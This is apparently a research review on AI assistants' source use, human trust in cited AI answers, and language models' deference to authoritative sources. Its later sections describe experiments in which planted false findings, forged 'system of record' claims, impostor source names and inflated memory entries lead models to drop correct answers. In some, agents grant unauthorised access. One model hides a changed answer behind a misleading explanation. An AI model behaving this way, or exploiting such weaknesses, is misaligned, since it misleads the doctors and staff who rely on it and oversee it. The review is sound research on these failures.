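Much of the evidence on the products lawyers use today consists of individual cases. In April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes an October 2026 case in which a person who wrote court filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Such cases, some of which end in sanctions, show that the problem persists but not how common it is. A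 public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that both companies' tools make plausible statements of the law and then cite real cases that do not support them. A lawyer can detect this kind of error only by reading the cited case.

### What assistants do to news reports

Unlike legal tools, consumer assistants such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity are not confined to one vetted archive, so their answers can draw on a trustworthy news report but also on anything else they find or learned in training. The BBC published a test of how such assistants handle news in February 2025. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public-service broadcasters, then coordinated a larger version in other countries (EBU, 2025).

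Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from AI assistants in 14 languages, based on 30 core questions about current events, according to Heise's *European Broadcasting Union*. They ran the tests in June and July 2025 and assessed accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the assistant separated opinion from fact. In a toolkit based on the project, the EBU and BBC define a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user.

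| Result | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant issue | 45% |
| At least one issue, including lesser ones | 81% |
| Serious sourcing problem | 31% |
| Major accuracy problem, such as invented or outdated details | 20% |

The last two figures add up to more than 45%, so at least 6% of answers had both problems. The sourcing figure also covers missing attributions, so some of the answers it counts may be correct. Attributing a claim to an outlet that never made it is more serious and is usually an unfaithful statement. Outdated details can appear because the assistant chose an old report (a wrong source) or left out the report's date (missing context). The published totals do not separate these cases.

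Results also varied by product. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reported that Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The graders were well qualified to judge news, but they worked for organisations with a stake in the outcome. The EBU and BBC report also calls for giving publishers more control over how assistants use their content.

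The international study partly repeated the BBC's. The BBC's press release, reposted by drwebdomain.blog as *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), reported some improvement between the two. The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure, although the assistants it described were by then a year old.

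Broadcasters worry that the public will blame them for these errors. At the EBU's event that month, its head of business development for news, Luis Jiménez, argued that assistants hide bylines and editorial principles from audiences and so prevent newsrooms from maintaining trust. The concern is plausible because a reader who sees a false claim next to the BBC's name cannot tell from the answer alone who made the mistake. But grading answers shows only how often assistants make errors, so researchers have to ask readers whether they blame the outlet.

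### What a test of a clinical assistant has to show

Some AI assistants for doctors answer from licensed medical journals. They resemble the legal tools more than the news assistants, because the vendor controls the collection. The licence lets the vendor use the articles, and peer review gives some assurance about their quality, but neither shows that the assistant's answers are reliable.

A vendor's score on medical exam questions doesn't show how reliably its assistant uses the journals, because a language model may pick the right option from its training alone. Ratings of how much doctors like the answers have a similar weakness. In one study, law professors generally preferred AI answers to those of other professors. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that this design suited the study's educational purpose but not an evaluation of reliability.

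An independent evaluation of a medical AI assistant would need doctors to compare each statement with the cited article and with the patient in the question. Suppose a doctor asks about a child with kidney disease, and the assistant reports a dose from a trial in healthy adults. The journal is reputable, the citation is real and the paraphrase is accurate, but the answer could still harm the child because it doesn't say that the trial studied healthy adults. Error rates from law and news cannot replace this evaluation, because error rates depend on the questions, the documents and the product.

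### A closed collection or the open web

An organisation can control an assistant's sources by limiting it to a collection the organisation has vetted, but that collection will not answer every question. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off at Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. Iceland had scheduled a referendum for August 2026 on whether to resume EU membership talks, and the university was preparing to revive the service after years of inactivity.

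The researchers generated 287 questions from the public debate and had Google's Gemini models answer each one twice. In one mode the model used about 670 articles that experts had written and editors had approved between 2011 and 2013. In the other it searched the open web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers, some more than once. They could see which mode had produced each answer.

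The web answers addressed the question in 91.5% of reviews, compared with 48.5% for the closed collection. Most of the closed collection's failures were statements that the collection lacked the material, which is understandable for articles more than a decade old. Among answers that addressed the question, reviewers judged 89% from the closed collection and 85% from the web accurate, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

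Together, these rates mean that in every 100 reviews, the closed collection produced about 43 accurate answers and 5 inaccurate ones, while the web produced about 78 and 14. Switching to the web therefore added roughly four accurate answers for each inaccurate one. That is probably a good trade-off for someone curious about fishing quotas, but a poor one wherever a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer.

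The web answers also used weaker sources. In 35% of them, reviewers flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant, often because it was partisan or an opinion piece. The figure for the closed collection was 6%, but the two are not comparable, because editors had already approved the collection's articles and reviewers could flag them only as outdated. Most flags came from a single reviewer, and too few answers had two reviewers to show how often reviewers agree.

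Weak sources were hard to detect from an answer's text. Web answers with a flagged source addressed the question and avoided hallucinations about as often as those without one, and the differences in how well they read were not statistically significant. Reviewers judged 47% of them fit to publish, compared with 81% of the others, so they caught part of the problem when judging answers overall. A faithful summary of a partisan blog is still a wrong-source error, which comparing the summary with the blog will not reveal.

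A closed collection helps mainly by excluding unvetted sources and making it easier for the system to report that it has no answer. It does not make the model interpret sources more accurately, as Ask Practical Law AI's results show. As a compromise, Einarsson and colleagues suggest letting the web mode also draw on the service's own articles. They also recommend expanding and updating the collection, which would address its gaps directly.

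Telling a model which sources to prefer achieves much less. In a second experiment, the researchers reran the web questions with and without a list of trusted sites in the model's instructions. The list raised the share of citations to those sites from 12% to 21%. Small technical differences may have mattered as much as the list. In the main test, the model never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In the second experiment, which recorded citations in a different format and ran at a slightly different time, it cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. An organisation that needs its assistant to use only approved sources has to block the others in the software.

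## Why people trust AI answers more when they see a trusted source

People who read an AI answer can seldom see how the system used its sources, but they can see the sources' names. Research from before AI assistants helps explain why those names affect them. Katherine Stewart's experiment with hyperlinks found that trust in one website transferred to another when people inferred from a link that the two were related. In the same study, people were more willing to buy from a company whose website showed a picture of a building, apparently because it suggested a physical shop, and shoppers trusted physical shops more than online sellers. Any company can add such a picture at almost no cost, so it is poor evidence of how the company treats its customers.

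### How a link joins two reputations

In *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction*, Stewart and Zhang (2002) explain the effect through "entitativity", the degree to which people see separate things as a group. People quickly form an impression of a group, then interpret new information to fit that impression. Once they have judged one member trustworthy, they tend to judge the others trustworthy too.

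To test this, the researchers asked people to shop for a laptop using two websites, one from a computing magazine they trusted and one from a vendor they did not know. In a pretest with 114 people, a link between the sites made people think the two organisations dealt with each other more, but not that they were more alike. People who perceived more dealings trusted the vendor more, and those who trusted it more were more willing to buy.

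Some links carried the label "partner" and others "advertiser". People in the pretest thought "partner" implied a slightly closer relationship, but in a later experiment the labels made no difference. Readers may therefore pay little attention to the relationship behind a link. This is also a problem for AI answers, where a source's name looks much the same to the reader whether the vendor licensed the source's archive, the software found a page on the open web, or the model invented the citation.

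The later experiment also found that the link raised trust in the less reputable organisation and lowered it in the more reputable one. The size of these effects depended on the reputation of the organisation that displayed the link. When an assistant cites a broadcaster or a register, the assistant displays the link, and the source usually has no say in it. If readers respond to assistants as they did to websites, a little-known assistant gains trust from the citation and the source loses some. The broadcasters' fear of being blamed for AI errors is therefore reasonable, although experiments on company websites cannot confirm it.

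### Why people judge several components as one

An AI product combines components such as a database, search software and a language model, and each has its own error rate. Researchers who study automation call trust component-specific when people judge each component by its own record, and system-wide when one component's performance changes people's trust in the others.

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people monitor two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. The participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate of the whole system's reliability. If people averaged an aid that is right 70% of the time with one that is always right, they would expect both to be right 85% of the time, overrating the first and underrating the second.

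With only two gauges, the worse aid makes up half the system, so researchers tested systems with more gauges. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used four gauges and aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. People performed better when they had information about the aids and feedback on them, but they still largely treated the aids as a unit when deciding whether to agree with them. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, describe two similar experiments. Rice and Geels found the same effect with three perfect aids and one imperfect one. They and a third colleague later found it with eight gauges, and false alarms did more damage than missed failures.

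Rice and colleagues then asked 94 Americans about their trust in the equipment on an imaginary flight. Those who read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake had less trust in the masks, and also in other equipment such as the autopilot and landing gear. In a second survey, of 120 people, a faulty fuel light in a rental car similarly lowered trust in features such as the cruise control and brakes. Some of this spread of distrust may be sensible, since a faulty light could mean that the rental company neglects its cars. That reasoning is weaker for the gauge experiments, in which people could watch each aid perform.

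These studies mainly show distrust spreading from a poor component to good ones. With AI, the worry is that trust will spread from a good database to a model that misreads it. The gauge experiments support this worry only indirectly, by showing how hard people find it to track the reliability of each part of a system separately.

In *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) tested whether separate voices would help. They had 82 students use a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms. Some students had one voice assistant for the whole house, and others had a different one for each room. The automation worked perfectly for 12 rounds. Over the next 48, the living-room lights failed 40% of the time while the lights in the other rooms still worked perfectly.

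| Average trust, from 0 to 100 | One voice, before failures | One voice, after | Four voices, before failures | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, trust changed significantly only for the living room, so the separate voices kept trust from spreading between rooms. With one voice, trust in the three reliable rooms rose, whereas in the gauge experiments a poor aid had lowered trust in the good ones. Lopez and colleagues still count this as system-wide trust, because one room's failures coincided with changes in the ratings of the others. They acknowledge that the students may instead have been gradually learning how good the reliable rooms were. Average ratings had been below 50 even when nothing had gone wrong. The number of voices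 did not affect how often students used the automation in each room.

Other attempts to get people to judge each component separately have been less successful. In research that Lopez and colleagues review, people lost trust in a whole group of drones even when the drones differed in colour, wing shape and size. Long experience may help more, since three of the few studies that found component-specific trust ran over several days. A bank employee who uses an assistant every day might learn to distinguish a bad summary from a bad message if somebody tells her which summaries were wrong. Assistants usually make this harder by presenting retrieved records, background knowledge and inferences in the same voice.

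### What citations do to trust in AI answers

Experiments with AI answers test more directly whether a source raises trust in them. In spring 2024, Li and Aral showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI-generated answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025). Everyone saw the same text, but some groups also saw clickable references or other features. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score.

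References had a small but real effect, raising the trust score by 0.09 points. Highlighting passages by how certain they were had a larger effect, lowering the score by 0.16 points. Another group read an introduction based on Google's own, which said that "high-quality web results" support the answers but also listed some limitations. On average, it had no effect on trust.

Participants trusted answers with an invalid reference about as much as answers whose references were all valid. The difference was 0.02 points, which could be due to chance. This is limited evidence, because the invalid versions replaced only one link per answer with a broken link or an irrelevant page. The margin of error is also consistent with a drop of about 0.05 points, roughly half of what the references had added.

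An error that the researchers did not plant is more telling. Google's answer about how governments fight inflation included higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References still raised trust in this answer significantly. This was one of nine questions, so chance could affect this result more than the overall one.

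In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a website that used ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with no citations, one or five. Some participants saw links to pages that Google had found for the answer, while others saw only links from other people's questions.

Citations raised trust even when they were random, though less than valid ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Together with Li and Aral's results, these findings suggest that some readers sense when all the links are off topic but overlook one bad link among good ones.

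The model wrote its answer first, and the software then searched for pages that matched it. Even the valid citations were therefore not the sources of the answers, though the cited pages may well support them. Participants had no way to tell whether the model had used the linked pages or the software had found them afterward.

Participants used the mouse to check a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.77%), and they gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues had predicted this from a philosophical account of trust as "anti-monitoring", which holds that people watch someone less when they trust them. But checking might also have lowered trust, if readers found the web address unconvincing. The researchers controlled for whether citations were random, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

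### When a source helps people reject a wrong answer

A larger experiment found less of an effect. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American users of generative AI a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about snake plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and some screenshots included source icons, a statement of the chatbot's confidence, or both.

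Before participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator accounted for at most about 0.4% of the variation in their ratings. They trusted answers with source icons significantly more than answers with a confidence percentage, but not significantly more than answers with no indicator. Once the researchers revealed the correct answer, the differences between indicators disappeared, and trust depended mostly on whether the chatbot had been right.

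People therefore seem to lose trust based on a label once they see clear evidence of an error. But a bank employee has to act on a summary before she knows whether it is wrong. At that stage, the participants rated correct answers only slightly more accurate than incorrect ones (3.78 versus 3.63 out of 5), even though the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

The participants saw only a screenshot and could not open the sources, so people who can open them may do better. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people answered factual questions with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made people rely on the system more, whether it was right or wrong, while sources reduced their reliance on wrong answers. Warren and colleagues add that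 the people in Kim's research who checked the sources were better at deciding when to rely on the system, although they still accepted some wrong answers.

These results are compatible if a citation's effect depends on whether readers open it. Readers who don't open it may take it as a sign of careful work. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed felt that a link made it seem as if "they actually went in and did research". If readers do open the citation, they may discover that the answer is wrong.

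Citations can lead more people to act on a wrong answer, even when some readers check them. Suppose 600 of 1,000 readers would act on a wrong answer that has no citations. When citations are added, 100 readers open one and 50 of them find the error. If those 50 were otherwise as likely to act on the answer as anyone else, and the other 950 behave as before, 570 people act on it. But if the citations raise the share of those 950 who act on it from 60% to more than about 63%, the total rises above 600. The benefit of checking is smaller if the people who check are mostly those who already had doubts, as Ding and colleagues' results suggest.

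Telling readers plainly what a source does or does not support may work better than giving them a link. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) had crowd workers compare pairs of AI answers. The better answer in each pair drew on relevant passages, while the worse one used only partly relevant passages or relied on the model's memory. The workers judged each pair twice, first without notes and then with truthful notes about the answers' sources or gaps, such as a warning that an answer had "no traceable origin".

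With the notes, workers trusted the better answer more in 165 of 300 comparisons, up from 84. In many of the other comparisons, they still favoured the worse answer or neither, and some explained that the worse one was clearer or more practical. The gain may not generalise, because only 21 people took part and six of them supplied 180 of the comparisons. The notes also made it almost explicit which answer was better, and a commercial product could provide such notes only if it could detect its own weak answers.

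### Scepticism, verification and reliance

Blanchard and colleagues argue that many studies conflate scepticism, verification and reliance. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is checking the answer against another source, which a person can attempt without finding the error. Reliance is letting the answer affect a decision.

A person may trust an answer, act on it or check its source without doing the other two. The bank employee may doubt the assistant's summary but act on it because the exporter is waiting. She may open the original message but not understand the code. Or she may reject a correct summary without checking anything. A trust rating cannot distinguish these cases, and the main experiments on citations differ in how much they measured besides trust.

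| Experiment | Trust or scepticism | Verification | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Aral | Ratings of each answer | Clicks and time on the page, which are rough proxies | Only willingness to share the answer |
| Ding and colleagues | Rating of each answer | Whether people checked a citation | Not measured |
| Warren and colleagues | Ratings before and after the correct answer appeared | Not in the experiment; a separate survey asked about habits | Only intention to use or recommend the chatbot |
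| Łajewska and Balog | Which of two answers people trusted more | Not measured | Not measured |

Proxies such as time spent on a question can be hard to interpret. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who saw references spent an average of about six seconds longer on each question. The extra time could come from a few people reading a source carefully or from many glancing at one. Participants did not seem to notice invalid links even in the first answer they saw, on which they spent the most time.

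In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American AI users, about 95% said that they verified answers at least some of the time. Ding and colleagues observed a low rate of checking, although 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one. These findings are compatible because someone who verifies answers "sometimes" may still leave most of them unchecked.

Blanchard and colleagues found the same gaps across the wider literature. All 18 studies in their table examine reliance but, according to the table, only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. When people rely less on wrong answers after a design change, researchers often cannot tell whether those people became more doubtful, checked more often or got better at checking. An organisation needs to know which of these changed, because readers who never doubt an answer need a reason to check it, while those who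 check but do not understand the record need a specialist's help.

General warnings seem to do little. The review describes a trial in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used diagnostic advice. In an experiment with three kinds of task, descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people find errors. People in another study enjoyed using an AI search tool more even when it led them to worse decisions, so satisfaction is a poor guide to how well people use advice or find errors.

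Much less is known about assistants that carry an organisation's name. Blanchard and colleagues define organisation-backed advisers as systems that an organisation offers through its own channels, or that users reasonably believe give information on its behalf. A hospital's medical assistant and a retailer's service chatbot are both examples. The review found few direct studies of how people use these advisers in real settings, and no adequate evidence on whether people scrutinise them less than an ordinary web search.

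An organisation's brand may make people trust an AI assistant's answers more, because it links the assistant to the organisation much more closely than a citation does. Marketing that calls a tool reliable also encourages users to treat its answers as already checked. But a customer who has had trouble with a company may distrust its chatbot from the start. The effect of a brand could therefore differ between organisations, and results for an unbranded chatbot cannot show what that effect is.

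### From public experiments to institutions

Large experiments with the public isolate the effect of a design well. Li and Aral kept the wording constant and assigned people to groups at random, so the references must explain the difference in trust. Such results are useful to a bank or public body whose customers read AI answers, but they are less informative about its staff. Participants rated answers to questions they had not asked and lost nothing if they misjudged them, whereas an employee has to act on the answer and may have to defend it.

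The effect of this difference is hard to predict. Being responsible gives the employee a reason to check the answer, but a long queue of payments discourages it. She also knows the source better than a survey participant does, which could help her notice when the AI has misread it or make her more confident that it hasn't. Research on professionals who follow wrong automated advice is closer to her situation. Institutions can also change the outcome in ways that a survey cannot measure, for example by requiring a second person to read the original record before money is sent.

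None of these AI experiments compared a respected source with an obscure one while keeping the answer the same. Li and Aral compared links with no links, Ding and colleagues compared relevant links with random ones, and Warren and colleagues compared source icons with other indicators. The experiments show that visible sources can raise trust, but the evidence that an official register raises it more than an unknown website does comes mainly from older research into links between companies. This difference is plausible, but it could be anything from negligible to large.

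An institution could test whether its staff's trust in an official register passes to an AI assistant. It would give staff the same set of the assistant's summaries, some of them wrong, and randomly attribute each one to the register, an unfamiliar supplier or no source. It would then record how often staff doubted a summary, opened the record, found the error and acted on the summary. If they acted on more of the wrong summaries when these were attributed to the register, their trust in the register would have passed to the assistant.

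## How AI models weigh sources that carry authority

A test of staff alone would miss how the model handles the sources before an employee reads its summary. The text the model reads usually includes the sources' names, and the model may have to choose between passages that disagree. If the names affect that choice, the model favours the register before any person decides whether to trust that source, and the employee may never learn that another passage disagreed.

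Source preference is a model's tendency to favour a claim because of its stated source. The term describes a pattern in the output and does not imply that the model holds beliefs about the source. The pattern probably comes from training text, in which people tend to treat government agencies and established newspapers as more credible than strangers.

To measure how much a source's authority affects an AI model's answers, researchers keep a claim the same and change only its stated source. If the answers change by more than chance would explain, the source's name caused the change. Ordinary use cannot isolate this effect, because official sources also tend to be right more often and to be written in a different style.

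### Conflicting facts and swapped newspaper names

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) pairs of tables about an invented person, building or company. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to say which version was right. The researchers also invented the sources, so the models could not rely on what they had learned about a real agency or newspaper.

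The researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to each answer without sources, then added the sources and measured the change. If the probability of one answer rises from 50% to 60% when a government agency backs it and a social media user backs the other, the model's preference for the agency is 10 percentage points. They ran every comparison in both orders because models often favour whichever table comes first or last.

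Government agencies ranked highest overall, followed by newspapers and then by private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both agencies and newspapers to either kind of individual. All 13 favoured a claim with a named source over one marked "No source available". Nothing in the tables showed which of the conflicting claims was correct, yet when the models had the option to reply that the question had no answer, nine of them gave it an average probability of about 12% or less.

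Repetition reversed this ranking. When the same table appeared twice under one social media user's name, the models favoured it over the government's table, with an average shift of 30 points. Two copies from different users produced a shift of 34 points, but a single table that named both users produced a shift of only 6. Repeating the table therefore mattered far more than naming a second user. An index that holds several copies of one press release could have the same effect. This would be a cruder version of the lender's mistake of counting one register twice.

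*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with real news outlets. The researchers collected coverage of 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that presents articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets side by side. The models had to choose one article per event. In different runs, the researchers hid the outlets' names, showed them, or swapped them between articles.

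Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the outlets' names changed their choices noticeably. They often selected articles from right-leaning outlets when the articles carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name, so the name had more influence than the content. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes increased the skew. Choosing between news articles has no correct answer, so the experiment shows that outlet names influence models but not that they cause errors.

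A model's answer about which sources it considers credible does not reliably predict which ones it will choose. Khan and colleagues found that the match between stated and actual preferences varied widely across models and kinds of source. In 38 of 195 comparisons by Schuster and colleagues, a model significantly preferred one kind of source when asked directly and the other when resolving a conflict. An organisation that wants to know how its assistant treats a register has to test the assistant on conflicting documents.

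The form of a source's name can also affect how a model weighs it. One small model preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when given the service's name, but in only 53% when given its handle on the social network X. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit such gaps with deceptive names. A model usually has no digital signature to check, so it may have trouble telling a genuine register entry from a web page that claims to quote the register.

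### When the named source is wrong

Source preference is most clearly harmful when it makes a model abandon a correct answer. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions, then added a note attributing a different answer to "the verified source". In seven of the eight, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the previously correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception. Among the five open-weight models, tentative notes had the least effect and "verified" ones the most, so the models responded to how authoritative the note sounded as well as to its presence.

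In most of the models, the same wrong answer had less effect when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert. Developers already train models not to agree with users just to please them, and Kumar and Chopra asked whether this training would also protect against wrong sources. They examined the long list of numbers that each step of processing produces in the open-weight models. They compared these numbers with and without a source's endorsement and found a pattern linked to following sources. They found a pattern for users in the same way, then removed one pattern at a time.

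In the model Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 70 percentage points and with wrong users by 17. Removing the user pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 11 points and with wrong users by 42. Two other models showed similar but less clear results. A model that has learned to resist a mistaken user may therefore still follow a mistaken document. The researchers do not present removing these patterns as a ready remedy, and they did not test whether the altered models could still benefit from correct sources.

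In a larger audit, *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) compared kinds of source using 220,000 answers from four models to multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. They added a single sentence, such as "A subject expert chose option X". For a given question, X was always the same wrong option. They counted how often a model switched to X after answering correctly without the sentence. The models switched in 41.1% of cases when the choice was attributed to an expert and 12.5% when it was attributed to a majority of people.

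The audit also described the source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time.

| Model | Switched at 20% reliability | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

A model can be justified in switching from its own answer to a source's. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives a probability of 60% to its own answer and 5% to another option, X. A source that is right 90% of the time, and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, chooses X. The source is 81 times as likely to choose X if X is right as if the model's answer is right (0.9 against 0.1 ÷ 9). This changes the odds from 12 to 1 against X to almost 7 to 1 in its favour, so the model should switch. If the source were right only 20% of the time, its choice would be 2.25 times as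 likely if X is right. The odds would still be more than 5 to 1 against X, so the model should keep its answer.

Gemma and Claude changed in the direction this calculation recommends. Qwen followed poor sources as often as good ones, which is hard to defend. GPT-5.4's steadiness could mean that it had strong grounds for its first answers or that it ignored the stated reliability, and the audit did not measure the models' confidence. The smallest figures may also be partly noise, because Ravikiran and Vohra do not report how often an irrelevant sentence made a model switch to the same option. The models also could not check the stated reliability, which anyone can type into a document.

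Source labels do not always change what a model does. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models rated the same text slightly higher when it was labeled with their own name than with another source's. But they corrected every wrong earlier answer under both labels in the 209 sets of prompts compared. The errors may have been too obvious for a label to matter.

### A radiologist's word against a tool's

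Medical imaging is a harder case because the model can compare the claim with a picture. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tested four Claude models on 20 scans, each with a yes-or-no question. Each model first answered from the image alone, then received a false finding, either from an image-analysis tool it could call or in a sentence quoting a radiologist.

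Claude Opus 5, the highest of the four in the vendor's ranking, abandoned a correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the wrong finding came from the radiologist, but in only 1 of 13 when it came from the tool. Claude Haiku 4.5, the lowest, did so in 16 of 18 cases with the radiologist and 15 of 18 with the tool. The stronger models were much better at resisting a faulty tool but hardly better at resisting a mistaken person.

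The job title may not explain the whole difference. The model always received the radiologist's finding, as ordinary text, but it received the tool's finding only if it called the tool, and then as structured data. One model called the tool in only 8 of 15 cases, and the researchers counted the other 7 as resistance. The study was also a small pilot, since the researchers had planned to use 251 cases.

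The models' written explanations almost never mentioned the conflict. In one case, Opus 5 first wrote that the diaphragm had a normal curve. After reading the radiologist's false finding, it wrote that the curve was gone and cited the image as evidence. A doctor who read only the second explanation would have had no reason to suspect that the model had changed its answer.

### Does the format of a tool result carry authority?

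Tool results come with record numbers, field names and timestamps, which could make them seem authoritative whatever they contain. Justin Bronder, an independent researcher, tested this on Claude Opus 5 in three experiments in August 2026, reported in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026). Each conversation asked for the colour code of an invented item. The model could answer AMBER, ORCHID or SABLE, or abstain if it didn't have enough basis to choose. Bronder planted a code in the conversation, usually a wrong one, and varied where it appeared.

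On 9 August he compared four arrangements. The model always abstained when there was no code for the item anywhere, and also when one of the assistant's own earlier messages stated the code. When a tool returned a record containing the same code, the model adopted the code in 14 of 24 trials. The fourth arrangement added ten fields to the record, including one that marked it "unchecked".

| Where the wrong code appeared | 9 August | 13 August | 14 August (new set-up) |
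|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 24 | | |
| Earlier assistant statement | 0 of 22 | 0 of 24 | |
| Tool result | 14 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 57 of 60 |
| Tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 | | |
| Plain text announced in advance | | | 60 of 60 |

The "unchecked" version did not make the model adopt wrong codes less often, and it made the model use correct ones less often. When the planted code was correct, the model gave it in 11 of 12 trials with the ordinary record but in only 3 of 12 with the "unchecked" one. Since Bronder added all ten fields at once, he could not tell which of them caused this.

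On 13 August he repeated the main comparison. The tool result again had more effect than the assistant's statement, and the difference was statistically significant. But the model adopted the wrong code only half as often as it had four days earlier. Chance or an unannounced change in how the provider ran the model could account for some of the drop.

Earlier results suggested that the tool format carried authority. On 14 August Bronder tested this by telling the model in advance that it would receive two records, one from the tool and one as plain text, and instructing it to inspect both. Only one record concerned the item in question. The model adopted the wrong code in all 60 trials when it was in the plain text, and in 57 of 60 when it was in the tool result. The tool format was therefore not necessary for the model to adopt the code. The model probably did so because the instructions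 presented the record as something to use, whereas nothing had presented the assistant's earlier statement that way.

*The Compliance Trap* (2026) found a similar result in agents that browse the web. Misleading memories did as much damage in a system instruction as in a tool's output or on a web page.

In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a tool to verify the code. The model used it in all 144 conversations and adopted none of the wrong codes in the 96 trials that contained one. It also gave the right answer in all 48 trials where the planted code was correct. These results are encouraging, but there was no penalty for using the tool and it was never wrong, so the run does not show what a slow or fallible check would achieve. Bronder also changed the instructions for this run, which may have affected the results.

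The experiments tested one model on one artificial task. Nothing in the conversation indicated that the planted code was wrong, so the model may have been doing what the task asked when it repeated the code. The experiments provide little evidence about how often a bank's assistant would accept a false record, but they show that comparing a format with a weak alternative can make the format look more authoritative than it is.

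### How a system's own notes return as records

Bronder's experiments grew out of a practical worry about the unchecked conclusions that AI agents save. For example, an agent might read half of an email thread, conclude that a customer is on the enterprise plan, and save that as a note without anyone checking it. When another session queries the database about the customer four days later, it gets the note back with a record number and a timestamp. The note now looks like the result of a lookup, although it is still the first session's unchecked conclusion.

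Many agents now keep notes between sessions, and the notes often don't preserve where the information came from. An agent may update a user's profile if she says that she lives in Seattle, but it should ask her first if a third party says so. Yet both claims can end up in memory as "The user lives in Seattle". Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most of them adapted from existing products, with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some claims ended up with more authority than their source gave them. The other combination avoided this only because it stored none of the claims.

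Most combinations stored few of the claims from sources without authority, 26% on average. But about two thirds of the claims they did store lost the limits on their use. When the researchers gave agents memories without those limits, the agents took unauthorised actions in 50% of cases on average.

Rewriting can also remove doubt. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) found that two memory products turned a casual remark that someone called Alice had been promoted into a definite statement that she had administrator access. Memory can also mislead an agent without an attacker. In some test sessions, Alice had once been an administrator, but the memory never received an update saying she had lost that role. The agent then approved about 70% of the requests made in her name, all of which exceeded her real access rights.

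In Kwon's experiment, models responded to how confident a claim sounded, not to who had made it. He gave five models the false claim that Alice was an administrator, in different wordings. When the claim was stated flatly, all five granted unauthorised access in 81% of requests, and adding a forged "system of record" as the source made no difference. When the claim in memory was worded as "probably", the rate fell to between 0% and 40%. A "verified source" is both authoritative and confident, so some of the effect in other experiments may also come from tone.

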